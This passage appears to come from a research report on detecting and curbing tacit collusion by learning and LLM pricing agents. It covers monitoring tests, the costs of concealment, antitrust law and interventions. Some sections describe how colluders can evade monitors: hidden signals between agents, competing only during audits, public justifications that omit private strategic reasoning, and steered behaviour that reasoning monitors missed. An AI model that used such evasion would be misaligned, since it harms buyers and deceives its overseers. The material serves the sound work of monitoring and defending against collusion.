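The one-round punishers stand out because 14 situations lead to the pair of $3 bids, which then leads back to $6. The grim-trigger pair looks competitive because all its situations except the pair of $6 bids lead permanently to $3, so the high price is alone in a smaller part of the graph. The stubborn pair also looks competitive, because it never punishes and the measures ignore prices.

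Eschenbaum and Meylahn developed the measures on the 101 equilibria of their three-price game, which has nine situations. The in-degree can be at most 9 and the maximum betweenness at most 8. In the 28 equilibria whose main outcome is competitive, the in-degree averages 6.75 and the maximum betweenness is always 1. In the 25 fully collusive equilibria, the in-degree averages 2.48 and the maximum betweenness averages 7.52. The 48 partly collusive equilibria fall in between.

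These differences are weaker evidence about genuine competition than they seem, because all but one of the "competitive" equilibria contain the grim trigger described earlier. The comparison is mostly between forgiving and unforgiving colluders.

A test on learned policies was more informative because it included agents that did compete. Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with 15 prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The Collusion Index correlated with maximum betweenness (+0.67), attractor in-degree (−0.67) and the average number of steps to the attractor (+0.57). Learned policies almost never hid a high price behind a grim trigger, so the failure to detect such cases mattered little here.

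A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained. The measures carried almost no information at a discount factor of 0.1, where few pairs colluded. At 0.95, the correlations with maximum betweenness and in-degree were +0.73 and −0.56. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff that works across markets, so a monitor can use the graph to choose which pairs to examine but cannot classify a pair from the graph alone. The monitor would also have to calculate separately whether deviations lose money, because a bottleneck doesn't show this.

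### Separating collusion from network market power

The power generators that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained are harder to map. They chose from a continuous range of bids, and each saw its own output and profit and the price at each point in the network, but not the other generators' bids. The researchers combined three behavioural tests in the three congested markets mentioned earlier.

Two of these tests were described earlier. The punishment test made one generator deviate by repeatedly choosing the most profitable bid against its rivals' latest bids, and the short-sightedness test retrained the agents with little memory or patience. The best-response test started from the learned bids and let the generators take turns switching to their most profitable bid. If the learned bids were collusive, the first switches should be profitable, but profits should eventually fall below their original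 level.

All three tests pointed to collusion in the two markets with low demand, and none did in the market with medium demand. In one of the low-demand markets, only two of the three rivals clearly retaliated, but that was enough to make the deviation unprofitable. A monitor that checked only the third rival would have missed the punishment.

The agreement between the tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Agents with almost no memory can hardly respond to an earlier deviation, so retaliation was almost certain to disappear in the short-sightedness test. Some of the rivals' lower bids in the punishment test could also have been ordinary best responses, which the test did not subtract.

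The best-response test is good at identifying market power, because a generator protected by congestion may already be making its most profitable bid. It is much worse at separating collusion from a failure to learn. Two agents that simply keep bidding $6 in the task market would also look collusive, because either could earn more by switching to $4. The other would then bid $3, and both would end up at the competitive profit of $1.

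### Agents that answer at random or keep learning

Random choices can look like a response to a forced cut. Suppose an agent bids $6 in 90% of rounds and $4 in the rest. Two independent copies would make different bids in 18% of rounds even without a forced cut. Tran and Yu reduce this noise by giving both copies of a market the same random seeds, so the agents make the same choices until the cut changes what they see.

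The method works best when the monitor runs the model itself. In checks without a forced cut, models that Tran and Yu ran on their own server gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls. Models they reached through OpenAI's interface did so in 23% to 45%, because the interface does not guarantee repeatable answers. This variation adds noise without biasing the verdict, so the monitor needs more repetitions. Strategy graphs are harder to adapt, since a random policy can lead from one situation to several others.

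A frozen copy of an agent that keeps learning shows only how the agent would respond at that moment. Arslan and colleagues therefore repeated their test every 1,000 rounds during training. Repeating the test can show when retaliation appears or disappears, but not what the agent would learn from the price cut.

If an agent keeps learning during the test, the monitor may confuse retaliation with learning, as it could with the bandit learner, which lowers its bid only after losing many rounds. To tell them apart, the monitor can run a frozen copy of the agent alongside a copy that keeps learning. Any response from the frozen copy was already part of the agent's policy, and any difference between the two copies comes from learning.

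A monitor can also retrain one algorithm by itself. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes this test on the reasoning that algorithms need to learn at the same time to collude. If the rival's policy stays frozen, the retrained agent might discover a profitable plan it never tried, like the alternating bids of $4 and $3. But failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

These tests are easiest in a market that the monitor can copy. For a deployed agent that nobody can copy, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of its market or comparing forced price changes across similar real markets, which would give less precise results. They also warn that a one-period price cut can miss agents that punish only large or persistent deviations. A monitor should therefore vary the size and length of the cut.

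## What it costs to hide collusion

Monitoring can help buyers even if it never catches anyone, because colluders who want to avoid an alarm have to overcharge less often or by a smaller amount. The profit they give up to look competitive is the concealment cost.

Suppose the two agents in the task market both bid $6 in a fraction f of rounds and both bid $3 in the rest. Each earns an average of

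2.50f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 1.5f

dollars a round. If they look competitive 80% of the time, f is 0.2 and each earns $1.30 of a possible $2.50. The concealment cost is $1.20 a round for each agent, and the buyer's average price falls from $6 to $3.60.

Hiding also leaves the agents with less future profit to protect. Suppose each round is collusive with probability f and any undercutting leads to competition forever. An agent that undercuts a $6 bid gains 50 cents now and loses an average of 1.5f dollars in every later round, so the scheme holds when

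δ ≥ 1/(1 + 3f).

The minimum patience required is 0.25 when the agents always collude, 0.63 when they collude in 20% of rounds and 0.94 when they collude in 2%. Software that reprices every few minutes could easily meet any of these minimums. Coordination is probably harder, because both agents have to collude in the same rounds without exchanging messages.

The cost of hiding collusion also depends on what the monitor knows, because colluders can hide only among bids that competitors sometimes make. If the monitor knows that the task costs $1, and therefore that competitors would never bid $6, a single round at $6 would reveal the collusion.

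### The square-root limit

Suppose instead that costs vary, so that two competing agents each bid $3 half the time and $6 half the time, independently of each other. Their bids match in 50% of rounds. Colluders match bids in a fraction f of rounds and compete in the rest, which raises the match rate to 0.5 + f/2. The monitor knows that the competitive rate is exactly 50%, but not which rounds are collusive.

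In general, let p(x) be the probability of observation x in a competitive round and q(x) its probability in a collusive one. Over the whole record, x then has probability m(x) = (1 − f)p(x) + f·q(x). The average evidence per round, in nats, is the divergence between m and p:

D = Σ m(x) ln[m(x)/p(x)] ≈ ½ f²χ², where χ² = Σ [q(x) − p(x)]²/p(x).

The approximation holds when f is small. Here χ² is the chi-square distance between collusive and competitive rounds. In the example it is 0.5²/0.5 + 0.5²/0.5 = 1.

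Each match counts towards collusion, and each mismatch against it, by an amount roughly proportional to f. The surplus of matches over mismatches is also proportional to f, so the net evidence grows with the square of f.

Over N independent rounds, the total divergence is about ½Nf²χ². If the colluders keep it below some limit B, the number of rounds in which they can collude is at most

Nf = √(2BN/χ²).

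If B = 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that no test can have a power more than √(B/2), or 10 percentage points, above its false-positive rate. A screen that flags 5% of honest pairs would catch at most 15% of these colluders. The table shows how little they could do within that limit.

| Rounds watched | Collusive rounds | Share of rounds | Extra matches | Standard deviation of matches under competition |
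|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 10 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 100 | 500 |

In every row, the extra matches amount to a fifth of the standard deviation, too few to distinguish from chance. Chance variation grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the number of collusive rounds that can be hidden grows no faster. Colluders willing to run a higher risk could hide more rounds, but the number would still grow only with the square root. Each collusive round costs the buyer an average of 75 cents, so 20 of them in 10,000 rounds cost only $15 in total.

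Simulations in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* show how the same law affects a monitor. When honest bidders were independent, increasing the record a hundredfold, from 200 rounds to 20,000, cut the smallest correlation that a test could detect half the time by a factor of ten, from about 0.22 to 0.022. A running alarm likewise takes much longer to detect fainter collusion. The earlier CUSUM example, with a match rate of 66%, corresponds to f = 0.32 and a delay of 138 rounds. At half that share, an alarm designed for the fainter signal would take about 540 rounds.

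*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for agents that coordinate through hidden signals. The more the agents' behaviour differs from innocent behaviour, the easier it is for a monitor to detect the signals, and the agents can reduce that difference only by communicating less. Hiding is harder when the monitor combines several kinds of evidence, because the agents then have to look normal in all of them at once. Ghanem proposes an experiment to measure the trade-off, but the paper's results are placeholders because the experiment has not been run yet.

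The limit applies only to what the monitor examines. The agents in the matching example would show no divergence if the monitor examined them one at a time, so they could collude in every round without being detected. The limit also treats rounds as independent. If the 20 collusive rounds in 10,000 were consecutive, the bids would match at least 20 times in a row, which would happen in only about one in 200 records from honest agents.

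### When the monitor is unsure what honest behaviour looks like

The square-root limit holds only if the monitor knows the competitive match rate exactly. Suppose it knows only that honest pairs match in 50% to 52% of rounds, perhaps because some share software. Two agents that would match in 50% of rounds under competition can then collude in 4% of rounds, and the monitor can't distinguish them from an honest pair that matches in 52%.

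That allows 400 collusive rounds in 10,000, and 40,000 in a million, compared with 20 and 200 when the monitor knows the rate. The number of rounds the agents can hide now grows in proportion to the length of the record, so a longer record no longer forces them to collude less often. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* proves that the square-root law governs detection only if honest pairs are nearly independent. The detection floor in its Ethereum data shows how far a real market can be from meeting that condition.

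A monitor in this position gains more from learning why honest pairs differ than from observing more rounds. If accounting for shared software narrowed the range to 50–50.5%, the agents could hide collusion in only 1% of rounds.

### Cartels that price to avoid suspicion

Economic models of how cartels respond to the risk of detection predate pricing software and describe firms that expect a penalty if they are exposed. A learning agent has no reason to respond to that risk unless penalties reduce the profit it is trained on or its instructions mention them.

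*Antitrust Enforcement under Asymmetric Information* (Besanko and Spulber, 1989) models an authority that sees the market price but not the firms' costs. The authority cannot tell a competitive industry with high costs from a cartel with low costs, so it commits in advance to a probability of bringing a case at each price. Colluders respond by charging smaller markups. In the task market, if the authority investigated bids of $6 more often than bids of $4, two colluding agents might settle for $4 and earn $1.50 each. In *Are Treble Damages Neutral?* (Besanko and Spulber, 1990), buyers can infer the cartel's costs from its prices and sue for damages. Enforcement raises welfare in this model if the damages are a large enough multiple of the harm.

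These models have no time dimension, so they don't explain how a cartel gets from the competitive price to a higher one. Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, first assumed that a high price level makes people suspicious. The model predicted a sudden jump in price followed by a decline, whereas real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine raised their prices over many periods. When he assumed instead that price changes make people suspicious, the model cartel also raised its price gradually.

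In this model, the cartel's long-run price is lower when detection is more likely or when damages are a larger multiple of the overcharge, but a fixed fine does not affect it. Once the price has settled, lowering it slightly would change neither the chance of detection nor the size of the fine, so the fine gives the cartel no reason to charge less. A large enough fine could still stop the cartel from forming.

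Surprisingly, a cartel charges more if courts calculate the overcharge from a lower competitive price. Damages equal the overcharge per unit times the quantity sold, and a higher price reduces that quantity. A lower competitive price makes the overcharge on each unit larger, so the cartel avoids more damages by selling less.

Monitoring can even help a cartel. *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) allows for cheating by members and finds that the risk of penalties can make the cartel more stable and let it charge higher prices in the long run. Chassang and Ortner explain that a cartel could use the threat of a regulatory crackdown to deter members from defecting. They report that the safe tests described earlier avoid this problem, because they create no new collusive equilibria even when cartels adapt to them. A firm that returns to competing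 will pass a safe test, so its former partners can't use the test to punish it.

### Steady prices as a side effect of hiding

*Cartel pricing dynamics with cost variability and endogenous buyer detection* (Harrington and Chen, 2006) simulated buyers who become suspicious when recent price changes look unlikely given earlier ones. The chance of detection in each period ranged from 5% to 50%, depending on how unusual the prices looked. The firms competed for 40 periods and then formed a cartel.

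At first the cartel raised its price steadily, whether costs rose or fell. This phase lasted about 25 periods in one run. After that, the price followed costs again, but only weakly. The table compares this later phase with competition and with a monopolist that has nothing to hide.

| | Competing firms | Ordinary monopolist | Cartel avoiding suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of price | 0.97 | about 0.5 | 0.08 |
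| Immediate price rise when cost rises by $1 | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.14 |
| Total price rise after three more periods | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.31 |

A monopolist also passes on less of each cost change than competing firms do. But the cartel's price was much steadier than the monopolist's, so most of the rigidity came from the cartel trying not to attract attention. Athey and colleagues explain steady prices differently. In their model, colluders hold prices still because they can't trust each other to be honest about their costs.

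The same caution could expose the cartel. Buyers who watch only price changes would see nothing unusual, but a monitor that compared prices with costs would detect how little they moved together. Harrington and Chen suggest that low price variance may be a sign of collusion. They acknowledge that the evidence from real cartels is mixed, citing Bolotova, Connor and Miller (2005) on two cases.

Their figures also give a rough idea of how much the risk of detection costs a cartel. With a constant cost of 30, the discounted profit from competing is about 3,680, and a newly formed cartel is worth about 3,950. By their demand formula, an undetectable monopoly would be worth about 4,900. The risk of detection therefore removes nearly four-fifths of the gain from colluding.

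That includes expected damages and the chance that an insider exposes the cartel, so only part of it is the cost of concealment. The slow price rise is especially expensive in this model because Harrington and Chen used a discount factor of only 0.75 per period to keep the computation manageable. They also ignored members' temptation to cheat, which might force the cartel to charge less.

The cartel gave up little in its final price, which settled just below the monopoly level of 65. The price first rose above its final level for several periods, because buyers had come to expect increases and a sudden stop would have looked odd to them.

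### What a timing filter would cost colluders

No study appears to have measured how much profit real colluders gave up to avoid a monitor. The closest estimate is in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, which uses bids from the Ethereum auction to calculate how much a group of colluding bidders could cost the seller while staying below the threshold of a correlation screen.

The timing filter described earlier, which sets aside pairs that bid at nearly the same moment, lowers that threshold from about 0.91 to about 0.50. Colluders that bid at separate times would then have to coordinate much more loosely to avoid detection.

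| Number of colluders | Seller's loss without the filter | Seller's loss with the filter | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92% of revenue | 0.46% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.34% | 1.81% | 58% |
| 5 | 10.56% | 4.57% | 57% |

The filter removes at least half of what the colluders could take. Colluders that bid at the same moment would also draw scrutiny, because they would look like one operator with several identities. A monitor that counts independent decision-makers would count them as one.

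These losses are hypothetical because the calculation changes only how the bids move together and doesn't identify any actual collusion. They are also losses to the seller, and part of that money could go to other bidders. If the threshold of 0.50 is too low, the filter sets aside some real competitors, and the saving would be smaller. The filter still leaves nearly half of the loss in place.

### Pricing agents under oversight

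A monitor can also intervene directly in an agent's pricing. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a study by Anto and Vazquez presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared passive logging, a single request to revise a price, and a veto in a repeated market with two sellers. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 or GPT-5.4 mini.

The veto brought Claude's prices to the competitive benchmark. On DeepSeek, the revision request worked better than the veto, but it pushed prices below the benchmark, so the sellers gave up more than competition would have required. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three forms of oversight. Anto and Vazquez estimate that the effect on their index of overcharging was −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision, but the ranking of the interventions reversed between models. A firm or platform would therefore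 have to test an intervention on the model it uses.

Based on the models' notes, the paper attributes the differences to how each model understood the rule. DeepSeek treated the regulator's price cap as a target to exceed, while GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit and stayed just below it. Claude's notes described the lower price as something it had discovered about the market itself.

When agents price just below a cap, the level of the cap determines how much of the gain from colluding they give up. If a monitor blocked every bid above $4 in the task market, two colluding agents could both bid $4 and comply with the rule in every round. Each would lose $1 of its $1.50 gain, and the buyer would still pay $1 more than the competitive benchmark.

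A warning is a milder form of oversight. One treatment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* only tells each agent in its prompt that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices may lead to intervention or penalties. An agent could respond by competing or by avoiding prices that look like a sustained pattern. To tell which, a monitor would have to check what buyers pay as well as how often its alarms go off.

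Oversight is also cheap to evade if software can recognise a test. Chassang and Ortner give the example of Volkswagen, whose software lowered its cars' emissions in tests but not in normal use. If two agents in the task market competed only during audits, and audits covered 1% of rounds, hiding their collusion would cost them 1.5 cents a round. Audits are much more useful if the agents can't distinguish them from ordinary trading.

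Reading what the agents write doesn't solve the problem. Anto and Vazquez looked at agents' private notes, their public justification for each price, and a structured flag in which they disclosed their own conduct. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the private notes, and sometimes even the notes didn't make the strategy clear. The flag was the most informative, but none of the three reliably showed how the agent had understood the rule. Anto and Vazquez point out that agents write all three for their own purposes, not for an auditor.

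Some agents may collude without hiding it. *Faithful yet Collusive* found that GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its pricing behaviour more closely than any other model's in markets with three sellers, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. Such an agent doesn't have to sacrifice anything for concealment, and a monitor that searched its reasoning for deception would find none.

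## What an alarm proves and who can act on it

Even an accurate screen raises mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 markets, 1% of them collusive, using a screen with 90% power and a false-positive rate of 5%. The screen flags 90 of the 100 collusive markets and 495 of the 9,900 competitive ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right.

Expressing the probability of collusion as odds makes it easier to add further evidence. Before an alarm, the odds are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the screen's power divided by its false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 18, so the odds rise to 18 to 99.

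The 1% is an assumption, because nobody knows how common tacit collusion is. If 10% of markets were collusive, the same alarm would be correct two times in three. A monitor can therefore raise the share of correct alarms by screening markets where collusion is more likely, such as those with few independent decision-makers.

### Adding a second test

Suppose the monitor runs a second, equally accurate test on the 585 flagged markets, and the two tests make errors independently. The second test flags 81 of the 90 collusive markets but only about 25 of the 495 competitive ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms are right. The monitor now misses 19 collusive markets instead of 10.

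Tests that use the same data rarely make independent errors. Steady costs may cause both a variance screen and an entropy screen to flag a competitive seller. If half of the competitive markets that fail the first test also fail the second, about 248 false alarms remain, and only 25% of the alarms are correct. A wrong cost estimate could likewise distort both the Collusion Index and an agent's measured regret. Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market adds more information, because that test's errors mostly have other causes.

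A second test can add little evidence of collusion, as in the case of the Ticino road builders. Imhof and colleagues ran two tests on the same bids, and the one that checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way flagged only about 33% of pairs during the cartel. A monitor that flagged only pairs failing both tests would have caught at most that share. After the cartel collapsed, 8% of pairs still failed both. The likelihood ratio of a double alarm is therefore no more than about four, which would raise a 1% chance of collusion to at most about 4%.

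Chassang and Ortner translate US standards of proof into rough odds. The last column shows how strong the evidence would have to be to meet each standard if 1% of markets were collusive.

| Standard of proof | Minimum odds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of evidence | 1 to 1 | 99 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 2 to 1 | 198 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 to 1 | 990 |

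Two independent alarms with a ratio of 18 each multiply to 324, which is enough for the first two standards but not the third. Judges disagree about these cutoffs, and a court would apply them to whether the firms broke the law, not whether their prices were high.

### Tests that competitive firms almost always pass

A monitor can also make its alarms more reliable by using a screen with lower power but far fewer false positives. A screen with 30% power and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 30 of the 100 collusive markets and about 10 competitive ones. Three in four of its alarms would be right, which is almost as high a share as with two independent tests of the first kind.

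The safe tests described earlier follow this logic, since competitive firms almost always pass them once there is enough data. A firm is competitive here if it always makes its best single-round response to the others. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) requires that competitive firms pass a safe test this reliably in every environment the authority considers possible, even if their rivals are colluding. For some safe tests, the false-positive rate falls exponentially as the record grows.

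False positives also matter because an unsafe test can help firms collude. Ortner and colleagues describe an authority that penalises every firm in a market if the winning bid changes suddenly. Suppose two agents in the task market have a discount factor of 0.2, too low to sustain bids of $6 with a grim trigger. Undercutting would gain an agent 50 cents now and cost it 37.5 cents in later profit. If the resulting price drop also brings a fine worth more than 12.5 cents today, neither agent will undercut. The threat of a fine thus makes collusion possible, and the test doesn't detect it because the bids stay at $6.

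A monitor can combine a safe test with an unsafe one and keep the safe test's guarantee, provided it acts only when a firm fails both. It could run a simple screen on every market, then apply the more demanding safe test to the markets the screen flags.

Colluders may still adapt. In about 400 procurement auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier work had found evidence of collusion, Ortner and colleagues found unusually few close bids and few winning bids near the maximum price. They suggest that the firms were avoiding screens that look for tightly clustered bids. But the resulting gap next to the winning bid fails another safe test, for missing bids. The evidence is only suggestive, because a cartel with a mediator to coordinate its bids could produce the same pattern.

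In the model, colluders who survive safe testing learn to pass, so a lack of alarms does not show that a market is competitive. The tests can still help buyers. In one example with moderately patient firms, passing the test reduces profit so much that collusion collapses. The main weakness of testing software this way is that an agent that has learned badly can fail without colluding.

### Why an alarm is not an offence

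Even a correct alarm may not reveal anything illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", in a passage that Hartline and colleagues quote.

US courts have not always required direct evidence of an agreement. Chassang and Ortner describe a 1946 case in which the courts convicted the largest tobacco companies on mostly circumstantial evidence, including years of nearly identical prices. More recent successful cases have almost always included evidence of communication. Stephen Breyer, writing as a judge, justified leaving tacit collusion alone on the practical ground that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will react.

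Plaintiffs used to present suspicious prices first, then obtain internal documents through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that parallel conduct alone is not enough to reach discovery. Chassang and Ortner believe a failed safe test might be enough, because competition cannot explain it. With software agents, discovery could produce code, prompts and logs even if no manager wrote to a rival.

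EU law also covers "concerted practices", which can fall short of a formal agreement. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* describes the 2016 *Eturas* case, in which a Lithuanian booking platform automatically capped travel agencies' discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it. That reasoning is hard to extend to firms that didn't know their agents had learned to collude.

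The UK has a similar prohibition, but according to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026), the CMA may also be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation. It would not then have to establish whether the firms had reached a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit. This makes a well-supported alarm more useful in the UK, because the CMA can address the harm without first proving an offence. The CMA says it is actively screening for algorithmic collusion, but it treats screening as part of a wider body of evidence and not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

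### Enforcement in late 2026

The main US cases concern competitors that share software or data. In 2024, the Department of Justice (DOJ) sued RealPage, which licenses rent-setting software to landlords. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports that a consent judgment in November 2025 barred RealPage from using detailed, real-time pricing data. In 2026, the DOJ proposed a judgment against Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager that used the software. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* reports that the judgment would bar the company's pricing tools from using non-public data from other firms, or even from another Willow Bridge property.

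The DOJ maintains that competitors can violate the Sherman Act this way without communicating directly. Its settlements do not test that view at trial, and The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a growing preference for negotiated outcomes. Appeals courts disagree about shared pricing software. Crowell says the Third Circuit deepened a split with the Ninth Circuit when it revived claims against Atlantic City casino-hotels.

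PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, a summary of an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, finds that courts are more receptive to antitrust claims when competitors pool confidential data and receive specific price recommendations than when software uses public information or a firm's own data. The DOJ's warning about criminal cases likewise concerns firms that knew their confidential data would help set competitors' prices. Two firms that independently deploy agents to watch public prices do not fit this pattern, even if buyers pay just as much.

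### Prohibiting the algorithm itself

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes closing this gap by banning certain pricing algorithms outright. He argues that courts look for communication because they cannot see the strategy in a manager's head. A program's strategy is in its code, so an authority could check an algorithm for a prohibited property without evidence of an agreement, either by reading the code or by entering data and observing the prices that come out.

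A ban would prohibit reward-and-punishment schemes. In the task market, a query about one situation would not identify such a scheme. A grim-trigger agent and a simple best responder both answer a $4 bid with $3, but after two bids of $6, the best responder undercuts with $4 while the grim-trigger agent stays at $6. The ban would therefore have to define which combinations of responses are illegal.

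Harrington admits that it is an open question whether the proposed ban is practical. A learning algorithm may acquire a prohibited strategy only after a firm deploys it, and reading the code of a language model reveals little about how it sets prices. Hartline and colleagues add that the data an algorithm receives in the market may differ greatly from anything a regulator simulates. The ban would also miss agents that charge high prices without punishing anyone.

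### What each monitor can do

| Monitor | What it can see | What it can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | Public prices, plus records and policies it can legally request | Investigate, prosecute, settle or seek changes to the market | It usually needs an agreement or concerted practice to impose penalties |
| Platform | Every bid in its market, plus any logs it requires | Change the auction, restrict agents or suspend them | It may not know the agents' costs |
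| Deploying firm | Its own costs, instructions, logs and policy | Test, retrain or switch off its agent | It cannot see rivals' policies and profits from high prices |

The first alarm in the earlier example justifies only mild action. It flags 5.5 competitive markets for every collusive one, so suspending every flagged agent would mostly hurt honest sellers. Requiring the agents to keep the records that a regret audit needs would burden those sellers much less, and could provide the evidence for a stronger step.

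A platform can act without proving an offence. Idowu and colleagues suggest sanctions ranging from limiting an agent's memory or communication to temporary exclusion and a permanent ban. The operator of a banned agent could return with a slightly modified copy, so a platform would have to track operators as well as agents. It would also need to avoid penalising useful cooperation.

A platform can change its auction rules for everyone without accusing any agent of collusion. With sealed bids, a colluder can undercut its partners without their seeing the bid at once. If the platform also kept winning and losing bids secret in the task market, an agent that lost at $6 could not tell whether it had lost a tie or its rival had undercut it. Several losses in a row would still suggest undercutting, and secrecy would have no effect on agents that never respond to rivals.

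A platform can also show buyers the cheaper seller more prominently. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* trained Q-learners under two rules of this kind, then tested them in the ordinary market. The Collusion Index was 0.07 after training under one rule and 0.04 after training under the other, compared with 0.88 without intervention.

### Training agents not to retaliate

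The same paper, from September 2026, proposes a method called CURB that changes how agents learn. It compares how often an agent takes each action after a rival cooperates, p(a), and after a rival undercuts, q(a). During training, the agent's profit in each round falls by

λ × ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A grim-trigger agent that switches from always bidding $6 to always bidding $3 would lose λ in every round. A stubborn agent would lose nothing, so the penalty alone could leave both agents at $6. CURB therefore also adds invented experiences to the training data, in which the agent undercuts and its rival does not retaliate.

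In Calvano and colleagues' market, combining the penalty with the invented experiences reduced the index from 0.88 to below 0.01. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. With three agents, it took a larger penalty to bring the index close to zero.

The mathematical guarantee is much narrower than these results. It covers two agents and rules out only high prices that depend on punishment. It also requires λ to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible profit in a round, which would be $5 in the task market. The penalty can discourage competition, because an agent that always makes the best reply to its rival's last bid also changes its bid after being undercut.

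Using CURB requires control of the agent's training and an estimate of what undercutting would earn. The firm deploying the agent could have both, but it would give up profit by using CURB. An authority or platform would therefore probably have to require the method, then check that the firm had not retrained the agent afterwards.

### Certification before deployment

In *Position*, an ICML paper, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) argue that firms should have to certify the behaviour of reasoning agents before letting them make market decisions. They tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, with 20 runs of 300 rounds for each condition. Every run began with prices near the competitive benchmark of $1.47.

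| Condition | Average price | Collusion Index |
|---|---|---|
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Also told that its behaviour and thoughts would be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| A language model imposed fines | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Internal activations steered towards competition | $1.49 | 0.01 |

The instruction to avoid collusion raised prices so much that profits fell and buyers were worse off. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, which suggests that the small model's limited ability was part of the problem. A firm that follows the CMA's suggestion to consider anti-collusion instructions would still need to test how those instructions affect prices.

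For the last condition, Riemer and colleagues added a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations as it wrote. Reversing the sign of these numbers raised the index to 0.78. Seven language models that read the agents' reasoning could not detect the change, so Riemer and colleagues conclude that only behaviour can show whether an agent is safe to deploy. The experiment shows that behaviour can change without a visible change in reasoning, but the researchers caused this by altering the activations directly. When they openly instructed agents to collude, the reasoning did change.

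They answer the objection that certification would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a rival's prices. They argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain, which may not be true of software. Another objection is that authorities could monitor agents after deployment instead. They reply that collusive agents leave no actionable evidence, but this goes too far, because behaviour that can reveal collusion in a certification test can sometimes reveal it in the market as well. The advantage of testing before deployment is that the examiner can control costs, demand and rivals.

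They also dismiss the objection that laboratory markets are too simple, arguing that real markets would make coordination easier. Some features of real markets might help coordination, but unequal costs and unfamiliar partners weakened collusion in other experiments.

Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that an adequate certificate will be hard to design. They want the test scenarios kept off the public internet and changed often, so that developers cannot train agents to pass. The choice of opponents would matter just as much, because collusion between Q-learners mostly collapses when they face unfamiliar ones. An examiner that used only unfamiliar opponents could therefore approve agents that would still collude with their training partners. A new prompt or model update could also change an agent's prices, and the firm would then need to repeat the test.
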